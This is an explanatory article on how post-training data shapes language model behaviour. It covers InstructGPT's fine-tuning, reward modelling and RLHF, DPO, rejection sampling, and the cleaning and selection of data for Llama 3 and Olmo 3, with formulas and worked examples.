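# Choosing and cleaning post-training data to shape how a language model behaves

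## How demonstrations and preference pairs change a model: the InstructGPT pipeline

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers train it on a very large body of documents, many of them from the web, to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, some stray news items and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two plain sentences.

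Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant with particular behaviour. Developers steer it largely through two kinds of data. A demonstration is a prompt with one response for the model to imitate. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Someone who wants to change how a model behaves can remove examples that teach the wrong thing, add demonstrations of the right thing, or train on preferences between better and worse responses. It is often hard to predict which of these will work for a given behaviour, and the way each one changes the model explains much of the difficulty.

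OpenAI's InstructGPT, announced in January 2022, is the usual worked example. Later pipelines have replaced many of its parts, but its stages and vocabulary are still in use. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network), and smaller versions with 6 billion and 1.3 billion. It then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Next, it trained a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. Finally, it used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own responses and an algorithm pushes it towards those that score higher. When the scores come from human judgments, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

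### The labellers and their prompts

The fullest account comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to provide the feedback. The contractors worked mostly in English from OpenAI's instructions. Candidates took a screening test that asked them to flag sensitive text, rank model responses and write answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for people who agreed with their labels about 75% of the time or more and whose written answers averaged about 6 out of 7. Of the 19 labellers who later answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

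OpenAI changed the labellers' instructions between training and evaluation. It asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and to reverse that order in the final evaluations.

Most prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's public test page. The researchers removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts and filtered out personal information. Labellers wrote the prompts used to train the first version, because people rarely typed instructions into plain GPT-3.

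| Stage | Training prompts from labellers | Training prompts from customers | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The 11,295 demonstrations came from a smaller number of distinct instructions, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction by swapping the sample questions and answers inside it. The responses were also short, and half of those to labeller-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

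### Supervised fine-tuning

A demonstration record stores a prompt and one response. For example, the prompt might ask how many moons Mars has, and the response might be "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos." In practice, the file holds a list of messages, each with a role (system for background instructions, user, or assistant) and its text, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training. Software then converts the list into one string of tokens, with special markers between the messages.

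Training lowers the following loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the demonstrated responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before that position, and $T$ the response's length. $D$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model has parameters $\theta$ and gives the demonstrated token probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The token adds nothing to the loss if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

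This is the pretraining loss, except that the sum runs over response tokens only. Developers mask the prompt tokens, so the model reads them but isn't trained to predict them. Without the mask, the model would also be trained to imitate users, including their typing errors, when the aim is for it to respond to their questions. In multi-turn conversations, developers train on either every assistant message or only the last. Either way, the wording of the responses matters more than the wording of the prompts, and Lambert advises focusing effort on the responses.

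Every token in the response counts toward the loss, so the model is trained to reproduce the fact that Mars has two moons, the clipped tone, the length of the answer and any mistake the labeller made, without distinguishing between them. A side result in InstructGPT suggests that this loss only loosely tracks what people want. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, and their predictions of unseen demonstrations got worse. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes, because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving.

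### Comparisons and the reward model

In the next stage, labellers ranked responses from best to worst instead of writing their own. They saw between four and nine responses to each prompt, most of them from the SFT models. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine, so about 33,000 prompts yielded at least several hundred thousand comparisons, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. In the Mars example, one pair might have "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos" as the chosen response and "Mars has several moons" as the rejected one.

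A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is a language model whose final layer outputs one number in place of token probabilities. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to response $y$, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y^+$ to the rejected response $y^-$ is

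$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y^+)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y^+)}+e^{r_\phi(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means lowering

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

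with $D$ now the set of preference pairs. Suppose an untrained reward model gives the precise Mars answer 0.5 and the vague one 1.0. The difference is −0.5, $\sigma(-0.5)$ is 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. After some training the scores are 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same loss, because only the difference enters. A reward model's score therefore has no absolute meaning, and OpenAI shifted its scores so that labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

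A difference of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge picks the higher-scoring answer, which happens to be about how often two InstructGPT labellers agreed. Those who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group hired without screening agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high, and it is in line with earlier work on summaries, where researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The training labellers still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, and to save money, only one person labelled most of them, so the reward model learns from noisy labels. In a test that split the labellers into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the group left out 69.6% of the time. This suggests that the scores did not depend heavily on particular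 labellers, at least within this pool of contractors.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

In the last stage the model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in this case) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A response that a model generates like this is a rollout. InstructGPT went through about 256,000 of them. The quantity to maximise is

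$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own responses $y$ to prompts $x$ from a set $D$. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before RL began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the trained model's responses. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

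The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses like the ones labellers compared. If training moves the language model far enough from those responses, it will produce odd text that scores well but that nobody would like. Human ratings of InstructGPT were best with the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2.

The objective has an exact solution, at least for an idealised model that can represent any distribution over responses:

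$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's score. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model can give three answers about Mars. It nearly always gives the vague one. A fuller answer, which adds that Asaph Hall discovered both moons in 1877, scores highest but comes up once in a thousand tries.

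| Answer | Score | Starting probability | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several moons | 1 | 79.9% | 59.2% | 34.3% | 1.5% |
| Two moons, named | 2 | 20.0% | 40.3% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
| Two moons, named, with discoverer | 3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 41.9% |

For $\beta = 1$ the three products are 0.799 × 2.72 = 2.17, 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and 0.001 × 20.1 = 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 3.67, gives the percentages. With a strong penalty, the model stays close to its original probabilities and the best answer remains rare. A weak penalty makes the best answer more likely, but also anything else that the reward model overrates. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score. In practice nothing has a probability of exactly zero, but RL learns from responses that the model samples, so a behaviour that never appears in them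 gets no reward.

### What each stage added

Labellers compared the finished models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They rated plain GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt containing examples higher, the SFT model higher still, and the RL models highest. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to the SFT model of the same size in about 73%. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly.

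The two kinds of training had different effects on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Using a standard question-and-answer prompt and automatic graders, Ouyang and colleagues found that 28% of full-sized GPT-3's answers were true, compared with 52% for the SFT model and 76% for the model after RL. Counting only answers that were both true and informative, the figures were 25%, 27% and 75%. Demonstrations seem to have taught the model to avoid falsehoods mostly by giving uninformative answers, while training on comparisons also raised the share of informative ones. The pattern is weaker with other prompts and nearly vanishes in the smallest InstructGPT, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

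The extra training made the model worse at some tasks. On SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, the full-sized GPT-3 scored 64, but its score fell to 58 after SFT and 44 after RL. OpenAI mixed some pretraining text into the RL stage, which brought the score back to 60 with little effect on labellers' preferences. The published InstructGPT was trained with this mixture. Raising $\beta$ instead did not restore the lost performance, even at a hundred times the normal value.

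InstructGPT picked up some habits that nobody meant to teach it. It hedged at length on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused this. They had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, so labellers may have favoured responses that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, as when a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training prompts that contained a false premise. Flawed preference data and missing examples would call for different fixes, but the researchers proposed the same first step for both, which was to collect data targeting the failure.

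The SFT and RL runs for the largest model used less than 2% as much computing power as pretraining. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), suggests on this basis that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and teaches few new ones. The reweighting formula fits that view. The RLHF Book accepts a version of it but rejects the stronger claim that post-training only adjusts style. It points out that base models trained by RL on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests. An ability can be present in the starting model to different degrees, and comparisons may not work at all for a behaviour that the model almost never shows.

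### Training on pairs without a reward model

PPO is awkward to run. It needs several networks in memory at once and a constant supply of fresh rollouts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it that starts from the reweighting formula. Solve that formula for the score and the result is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

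A model that has been optimally trained on some reward therefore contains that reward implicitly, in how far training raised or lowered the probability of each response. $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible response, but it cancels in Bradley–Terry, which uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. In the table above, for $\beta = 1$, training took the named-moons answer from 20% to 40.3%, a log ratio of 0.70, and the vague answer from 79.9% to 59.2%, a log ratio of −0.30. The gap between the log ratios is 1, which equals the difference between the two answers' scores.

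Putting the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta^+-h_\theta^-)\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta^+$ is the log ratio for the chosen response, meaning the logarithm of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $h_\theta^-$ is the same for the rejected response.

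The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the model's change in log probability as the score. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both responses score zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without that weighting. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

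The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, provided that the probability of the rejected response falls faster. The lost probability shifts to other responses, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the data.

### Where the responses come from

With a reward model, developers can also use rejection sampling, a simpler method than PPO or DPO. The current model writes many responses to each prompt (typically 10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), the reward model scores them, and developers run ordinary SFT on the best. They can select the top response to each prompt or the top responses across the whole pool. Selecting across the pool gives higher average scores but favours easy prompts. In Lambert's example with five prompts, one keeps two responses and another keeps none. Best-of-N sampling also picks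 the best response, but does so when the model is used, without further training.

Rejection sampling turns a preference signal into demonstrations, but like any selection method, it can only choose among answers the model already produces. If the Mars answer comes up once in a thousand samples, drawing 30 samples per prompt would produce it for about 3% of prompts of that kind.

The responses in this method are on-policy, meaning that the model under training generated them. (In RL, the "policy" is the model that acts.) Off-policy responses come from any other source, such as a labeller, a different model, or an earlier, quite different version of the same model. InstructGPT used both. Its demonstrations were off-policy, its comparisons came mostly from SFT versions of the model, and its RL rollouts were on-policy. DPO in its original form uses pairs sampled from the reference model. An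 advantage of a fixed dataset is that others can reuse it, but the responses are then off-policy. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the source of the data.

A correction helps most when it concerns something the model would actually do. If the rejected response contains an error the model never makes, making that response less likely has little practical effect. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model family, compares training methods on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions about form. The model scored 80.2 after SFT. Offline DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs, left it at 80.0, while online DPO, which draws new responses from the model during training, raised it to 86.1. RL reached 85.8, and RL followed by online DPO reached 89.6. This is a single benchmark,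 and the two versions of DPO may differ in more than the source of their responses, but the six-point gap between them is large.

### What a demonstration specifies and a comparison leaves open

A demonstration specifies the output the model should produce. The model is trained on every token of it, so a demonstration can teach a format, fact or manner that the model has never used. It doesn't identify what to avoid, because making one answer more likely lowers the total probability of all the others without singling out the bad ones. It also requires a person or model that can write a good answer.

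A comparison establishes only that one response is better than another. If the labeller had compared "Mars has several moons" with "Mars has one moon", the vague answer would have won, and training would have favoured it although neither answer is good. The label also doesn't record a reason. If chosen responses tend to be longer, warmer or more hedged than rejected ones, a reward model can learn to predict the labels from those features as easily as from correctness. However, comparisons provide negative information and apply to whole responses. The RLHF Book treats this as the main difference between RLHF and SFT, and links it to research in which RLHF carried over better to new kinds of task. People can also often judge an answer they could not have written, and Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is relevant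 to dividing a labelling budget between the two.

### The pipeline in 2025 and 2026

The order of the stages has changed less since InstructGPT than the role of the labellers. Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) describes open recipes from 2024 onwards as SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. The Allen Institute for AI still used that sequence for the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The amount of data has changed a great deal. When researchers repeated the first two Olmo 3 stages for *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they used 2.1 million demonstrations, about 165 times as many as InstructGPT used, and 150,000 preference pairs.

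A team of 40 contractors could not write that much, and models now produce most of it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the institute made preference pairs for the earlier OLMo 2. A pool of 20 outside models, plus intermediate versions of OLMo 2, responded to each prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then acted as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade text against written criteria. It rated each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random pick from the rest became the rejected one. Part of the Olmo 3 data was made without a judge. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 pairs take the chosen response from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter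 model in the same family, on the assumption that the larger model answers better. Another 125,000 pairs used a GPT judge.

Rewards for RL have moved in the same direction. Developers use programs to check answers where they can. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts with RLHF and follows it with automatically checked RL, one subject area at a time; the RLHF step also improved the model's reasoning, well beyond what one would expect from training on preferences. For open-ended tasks, the common substitute is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that an LLM judge applies one by one before software combines the results into a score. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), four of the five rewards came from a model judge given a rubric or an expert's answer, and the fifth came from hidden software tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend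 strongly on the quality of the grader, although its thesis is that post-training tolerates a good deal of error in rewards.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a pipeline without the InstructGPT kind of reward model. The model being trained also judges answers using rubrics, and RL improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. The model's blind spots may also affect its grades, to the extent that the rubrics allow it.

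DeepSeek-V4 is another of the 2026 models that combine features of demonstrations and RL. Its developers first trained separate specialists, each with SFT and then RL in one domain, and then merged them into one model by on-policy distillation. As Lambert and Timbers explain the general method, the student model writes its own response, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the relevant specialist. The student gets guidance as detailed as a demonstration's, but on text it wrote itself.

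Some of these pipelines use human preference datasets only for their prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses on-policy RL against a reward model instead of DPO, so that the training signal acts on the model's own rollouts. One of its candidate datasets was HH-RLHF, a well-known collection of human preference labels. The developers used the chosen and rejected responses to analyse the dataset, but took only the prompts for training. A publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied every score.

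## Cleaning and selecting data at scale: Llama 3 and Olmo 3

InstructGPT had fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, few enough for a small team to read. Nobody can read two million examples, and because models write most of them, the same flaws recur throughout. Developers therefore use software, much of it other language models, to clean and select post-training data.

Meta described this process in detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters. The models are old now, but later recipes use many of the same steps.

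### Six rounds of fresh data

Meta ran six rounds of post-training. In each round, annotators talked with the current models and compared two responses at each turn, usually from models trained differently. They marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and could then edit it to improve it. Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels and discarded the rest as too similar. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes many comparisons between two good answers.

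Meta trained the reward model on all the pairs collected so far. It ran DPO mainly on the latest batches, because these came from models close to the one being trained. Rejection sampling with the reward model produced demonstrations for the next round of SFT. As the models improved, Meta asked annotators for more complex prompts in areas where they lagged. *The state of post-training in 2025* (Interconnects, 2025) estimates that post-training Llama 3.1, the generation with the 405B model, cost more than $50 million in total, with a team of about 200 people.

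### How the cleaning steps work

Meta's researchers first cleaned the data with rules. In early rounds, they noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so they wrote software to delete or edit those examples. For phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", they adjusted the proportion of examples that contained them. A rule that matches phrases can't distinguish an apology for a real mistake from a reflexive one, so deleting every apology would also remove the examples that show the model when to apologize.

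Meta then fine-tuned its 8-billion-parameter model to label each example by topic, with a broad label such as "mathematical reasoning" and a narrow one such as "geometry and trigonometry". With these labels, developers can see what the set contains and change the proportions. Meta adjusted the proportions in every round, repeating some high-quality sources several times and using fewer examples from others.

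Meta also gave each example two quality scores. The first came from the reward model, and examples in the top quarter counted as high quality. The second came from a version of Llama 3 acting as an LLM judge, which rated general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and code on a two-point scale for bugs and the user's intention. Only full marks counted as high quality. The two scores often disagreed. Meta kept an example if either score was high, because this rule found the most good examples in an internal test. The drawback is that a bad example gets through if either score is wrongly high.

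Difficulty scoring prioritises examples that are more complex for the model. Llama 3 70B listed the intentions in each prompt, on the assumption that a prompt with more intentions is harder. This is a crude measure, since "Why is the sky dark at night?" has only one intention but a good answer requires some cosmology. Llama 3 also rated difficulty directly on a three-point scale.

The last step removed conversations that meant nearly the same thing as others. It used RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to turn each conversation into a vector (a list of numbers), then grouped similar vectors into clusters. Within each cluster, it sorted the conversations by quality score times difficulty score and went down the list, keeping a conversation only if it was not too similar to any earlier one. It measured similarity by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and around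 0 for unrelated ones. This catches paraphrases that a search for matching words would miss.

### Ten records through the filters

The records, scores and thresholds below are invented, but the steps follow Meta's order. A record passes if its reward score, given as a percentile, is at least 75 or if the judge gives it full marks.

| Prompt and response | Reward score | Judge | Difficulty | Outcome |
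|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many moons does Mars have? "Two, Phobos and Deimos." | 60 | 3 of 3 | 1 | Dropped, too close to 3 |
| 2. Name the moons of Mars. "Phobos and Deimos." | 55 | 3 of 3 | 1 | Dropped, too close to 3 |
| 3. Describe the moons of Mars. A full paragraph | 90 | 3 of 3 | 2 | Kept |
| 4. When does water boil? Correct, with five exclamation marks | 50 | 3 of 3 | 1 | Kept after editing |
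| 5. Shorten this sentence. A needless apology, then a good version | 70 | 3 of 3 | 1 | Kept |
| 6. You gave me the wrong date. An apology, then the right date | – | – | – | Dropped to reduce apologies |
| 7. Write a query that joins four tables. Correct but untidy code | 40 | 1 of 2 | 3 | Dropped for quality |
| 8. Prove that √2 is irrational. A correct but curt proof | 85 | 2 of 3 | 3 | Kept on reward score |
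| 9. What is the capital of Australia? A friendly paragraph about Sydney | 80 | 2 of 3 | 1 | Kept on reward score |
| 10. Write a haiku about rain. A plain haiku | 30 | 3 of 3 | 2 | Kept on judge's score |

Six records remain, and one of them, record 9, is wrong. It stayed because the reward model scored it highly for its friendly tone, and the judge's objection to its accuracy didn't count. The rule against apologies chose a record to remove at random, and removed one where the apology was warranted. Among the three Mars records, the paragraph-long answer ranks first because its quality times difficulty is 6, against 3 for the others. The filter removed the other two, which were the only examples of a short answer to a short question about Mars, so a filter like this can make a model more long-winded.

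The loss of record 7 resembles a problem Meta had with Llama 3. Meta asked earlier versions of the model to grade code for correctness and style, and kept only examples that passed on both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. Meta then kept the most challenging prompts and had their responses revised until they passed.

Filtering can't fix some problems because they need new information. Training the 405B model on code it had written did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta got better results by running the code through syntax checks and unit tests, returning the errors to the model, and keeping only the dialogues that ended with a passing solution. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model then corrected them. Other data targeted particular behaviours, such as declining factual questions the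 model can't answer correctly.

### Dolci, the open data behind Olmo 3

Meta collected its data internally. The Allen Institute for AI published the Olmo 3 data as Dolci, which has separate sets for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. *Olmo 3* lists the sources of every prompt. The totals for the Instruct model are as follows.

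| Kind of prompt | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 446,371 | 72,465 |
| Logic puzzles and checkable reasoning | 470,454 | 0 |
| Coding | 328,614 | 41,647 |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 27,089 |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 0 |
| Safety | 110,295 | 26,671 |
| Science | 103,825 | 35,008 |
| Multilingual | 99,987 | 6,523 |
| Synthetic multi-turn conversations | 0 | 10,000 |
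| Other | 95,050 | 40,519 |
| Total | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |

The largest source of ordinary chat, with about 302,000 prompts, is WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Most of the rest comes from earlier open datasets or from models prompted to write questions as an invented persona. The institute replaced any GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 responses in the older datasets with new ones from GPT-4.1.

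Olmo 3's filters rely more on rules than Meta's did. They remove examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or heavy repetition, and responses that mention another developer or a training cutoff date, which would teach Olmo a false identity. They also remove reasoning that contains too many Chinese characters or expresses Chinese political values, a sign that much of the data comes from Chinese models. Where possible, programs check responses by running code against test cases or verifying that a response obeys a stated constraint. A topic filter reduces the number of excess greetings and of requests that don't suit a text model, such as requests for images. The institute also removes training examples that overlap with the benchmarks, meaning that at least half of a test question's eight-word sequences also occur in the example.

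The institute judged topic filtering by trying the model on a small set of hand-written questions, which staff call a "vibe test", so the evidence that filtering helps is informal. Researchers who later inspected Dolci's preference pairs still found safety defects.

To decide how much of each kind of data to include, the institute fine-tuned Olmo 2 on a base set of 100,000 examples, then repeated the run with up to 100,000 more from a single category. The table gives some of the results, with an average over eight benchmarks. MATH tests mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare chat responses. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about form.

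| Training set | Average | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.0 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| Base + WildChat | 30.9 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| Base + precise instructions | 30.7 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| Base + mathematics | 29.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
| Base + code | 28.7 | 6.9 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
| Base + safety | 27.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 56.0 |

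Each added category of data helps most on the benchmark it resembles, and several lower scores on others. Mathematics data doubles the MATH score but lowers the IFEval score by nearly eight points. Safety data lowers the average by two points, but none of the eight benchmarks measures safety, and the institute kept some of it. The experiments add one category at a time to a small base, on an older model, so they provide little evidence of how the categories interact in a mixture of two million examples.

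### A thousand examples or two million

In 2023, it was unclear whether a model needed so many demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference training. Human evaluators rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's for 43% of prompts. The researchers concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little fine-tuning to learn how to present it.

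LIMA measured whether people liked the model's answers to fairly open-ended prompts. A thousand good examples were enough to do well on that measure, though people still preferred GPT-4's answers in 57% of comparisons. LIMA did not show that a thousand examples are enough to make a model good at mathematics, calling software tools or following a list of formal constraints. Much of Dolci covers these skills. Nearly a third of its demonstrations are logic puzzles, checkable reasoning problems and tool calls, and the mixing experiments suggest that each skill needs its own data.

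A newer experiment falls between the two in size. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose SFT data for small base models over five rounds. The agents could use at most 40,000 examples per round and had to improve the models in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science at the same time. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, raised held-out scores by 2.3 points on average. Two others changed them by +0.6 and −0.3 points. In seven of the nine set-ups, the best checkpoint on the benchmarks the agents could see came before the last round, so further rounds of selection often made the results worse.

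The gains were uneven. With Claude Code's data, one 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.7 to 38.5 on medical questions but fell from 38.9 to 34.6 in mathematics. Wang and colleagues note that before training, this model often failed to end its answers, so part of the medical gain may come from learning the format, as LIMA would predict. Learning the format less easily explains the loss in mathematics.

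More preference data isn't always better either. The institute tuned the size of Olmo 3's preference set because stopping training early gave better models than continuing.

### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the difference between the two responses in a preference pair can matter more than the quality of the chosen one, which developers ordinarily try to maximize. If the chosen response is consistently better than the rejected one in some respect, the model can learn to improve in that respect, even when it already writes better responses than either.

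In their simplest experiment, they counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally produced 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the number to 1.1, and using three headings in both responses barely changed it. Since no response in the training pairs had more than three headings, this is strong evidence that the model learned to add headings from the gap between chosen and rejected responses. It also shows that training on pairs can overshoot badly.

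The effect also holds for general quality but is smaller. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed all responses from models about as capable as Llama 3.2 3B or better. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

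The main test used Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute. Its original preference data came from strong models, with GPT-4o as judge. Labelling 271,000 prompts this way cost about $10,000. Interconnects estimates that human labels cost $5 to $20 each, so using them would have cost at least $1.3 million. Geng and colleagues replaced both the strong models and the judge by using Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one.

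| Model | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, source of rejected responses | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, source of chosen responses | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 |
| The same after DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |
| The same after DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The last two rows differ by 0.4, which is too little to show that the cheap data is better, but the two are clearly comparable. GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's answer was better in 80.5% of pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels in place of that assumption made little difference.

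The researchers also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until their quality matched the level of the model being trained, but made little difference beyond that. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model.

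Training did harm when the 72B model's responses were chosen over those of the 32B or 14B model. The probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own. Meta had guarded against a related problem in Llama 3 by adding a small SFT term to the DPO loss, which keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely.

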